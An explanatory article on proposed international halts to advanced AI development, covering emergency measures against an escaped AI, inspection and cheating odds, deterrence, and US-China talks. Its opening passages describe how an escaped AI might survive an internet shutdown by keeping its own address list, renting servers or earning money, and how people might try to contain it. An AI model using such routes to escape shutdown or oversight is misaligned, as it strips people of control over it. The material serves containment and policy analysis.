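Shutting down the internet would kill no one directly, but hospitals, banks, emergency services and traffic control depend on it. To shut it down, the United States might attack the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the system's central servers have their headquarters in the country. Most attempts to look up an address would fail after about a day, when stored copies of the records expired. Most people could then no longer reach websites, but an AI that had kept its own list of addresses could still use the internet.

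Other methods would need far more cooperation. The government could try to make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that carry traffic between networks, but most of these operators are probably abroad. It could also cut physical connections, but there are more than a thousand exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite links would remain. None of these methods would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied, and people would have to remove it without the internet.

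The third measure is to release software against the AI. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself and use up the computing power the AI needs. Another would hunt for the AI and delete it. Nobody has shown that either would work against a highly capable AI, and the software might itself escape control.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that preventing the situation matters most. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would do far less damage when responders know where the AI is. A register of chips would help them locate it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis also suggest identity checks at cloud companies and online banks, which would make it harder for an escaped AI to rent servers or earn money.

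### Power, cheating and lost benefits

Governments that can track chips, inspect data centres and question researchers could use those powers against their critics. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the present course is worse, because it could leave superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. Their argument holds only if somebody could control a superintelligence, which they consider unlikely on the present course, and it won't persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming. Narrow powers, public reporting and control by several governments would reduce the risk of abuse whether or not the argument holds.

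Cheating becomes easier as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a secret project needs ten sites for a year, and inspectors have a 20% chance of finding each one in that time. They will find at least one with probability

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

After two years of threefold gains, the project needs only about one site. The chance of catching it falls to 20% because the inspectors, though as good as before, have much less to find. This is another reason why the draft includes measures to stop research as well as large training runs.

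The draft also makes a risky compromise by letting countries keep their chips. A country that left the agreement could start a large training run at once. If all the countries had dismantled their chips and chip factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, giving other countries far more time to respond. But countries would also lose the services that existing AI provides. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis describe a middle course in which governments stop only the production of new chips. Rivals could check this easily by watching a few dozen factories, and everyone could keep using the chips they had.

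A long halt would delay medical discoveries and other benefits that more capable general models might bring. Scher and colleagues would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. That preserves some of the benefits, but nobody knows how many, because the most valuable uses of future models may be ones nobody has thought of. Investors would also lose money, since companies are building data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving, and these companies will fight a halt harder as they build more.

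*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes restraining AI development through deterrence, with states threatening to sabotage any rival project that might upset the balance of power. This needs less trust than a treaty. Barnett and Scher object that it works only while each side can see the other's projects and stop them in time. Smaller and better hidden training runs would make both harder, so deterrence would erode in much the same way as a compute limit. A mistaken belief that a rival was about to succeed could also start a war.

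### The United States and China

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. In August 2026, Barnett still thought world leaders were unlikely to accept intrusive inspections, though they might if they came to see inspections as the only way to avoid a catastrophic race.

The two governments have since begun to talk. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement the next day used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". These steps do not limit training or allow inspections of data centres, but MIRI's team also recommends starting with measures that build confidence. Barnett suggests that each side tell the other where its major data centres are and how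 capable its unreleased models have become. Lists of data centres would be a useful early test because satellites could check much of the information in them.

MIRI, a research group, wrote a complete draft agreement, but no government has to respond to it. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but Druzin and colleagues note that it doesn't specifically address the risk of extinction.

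Negotiating a treaty with real inspections could take too long to keep up with the technology. The talks that led to the first START treaty opened in 1982, and the two sides signed it in 1991. If AI talks took nine years while algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations at the start would need about 5 × 10²¹ by the signing, half the level at which MIRI's draft would start to require approval.
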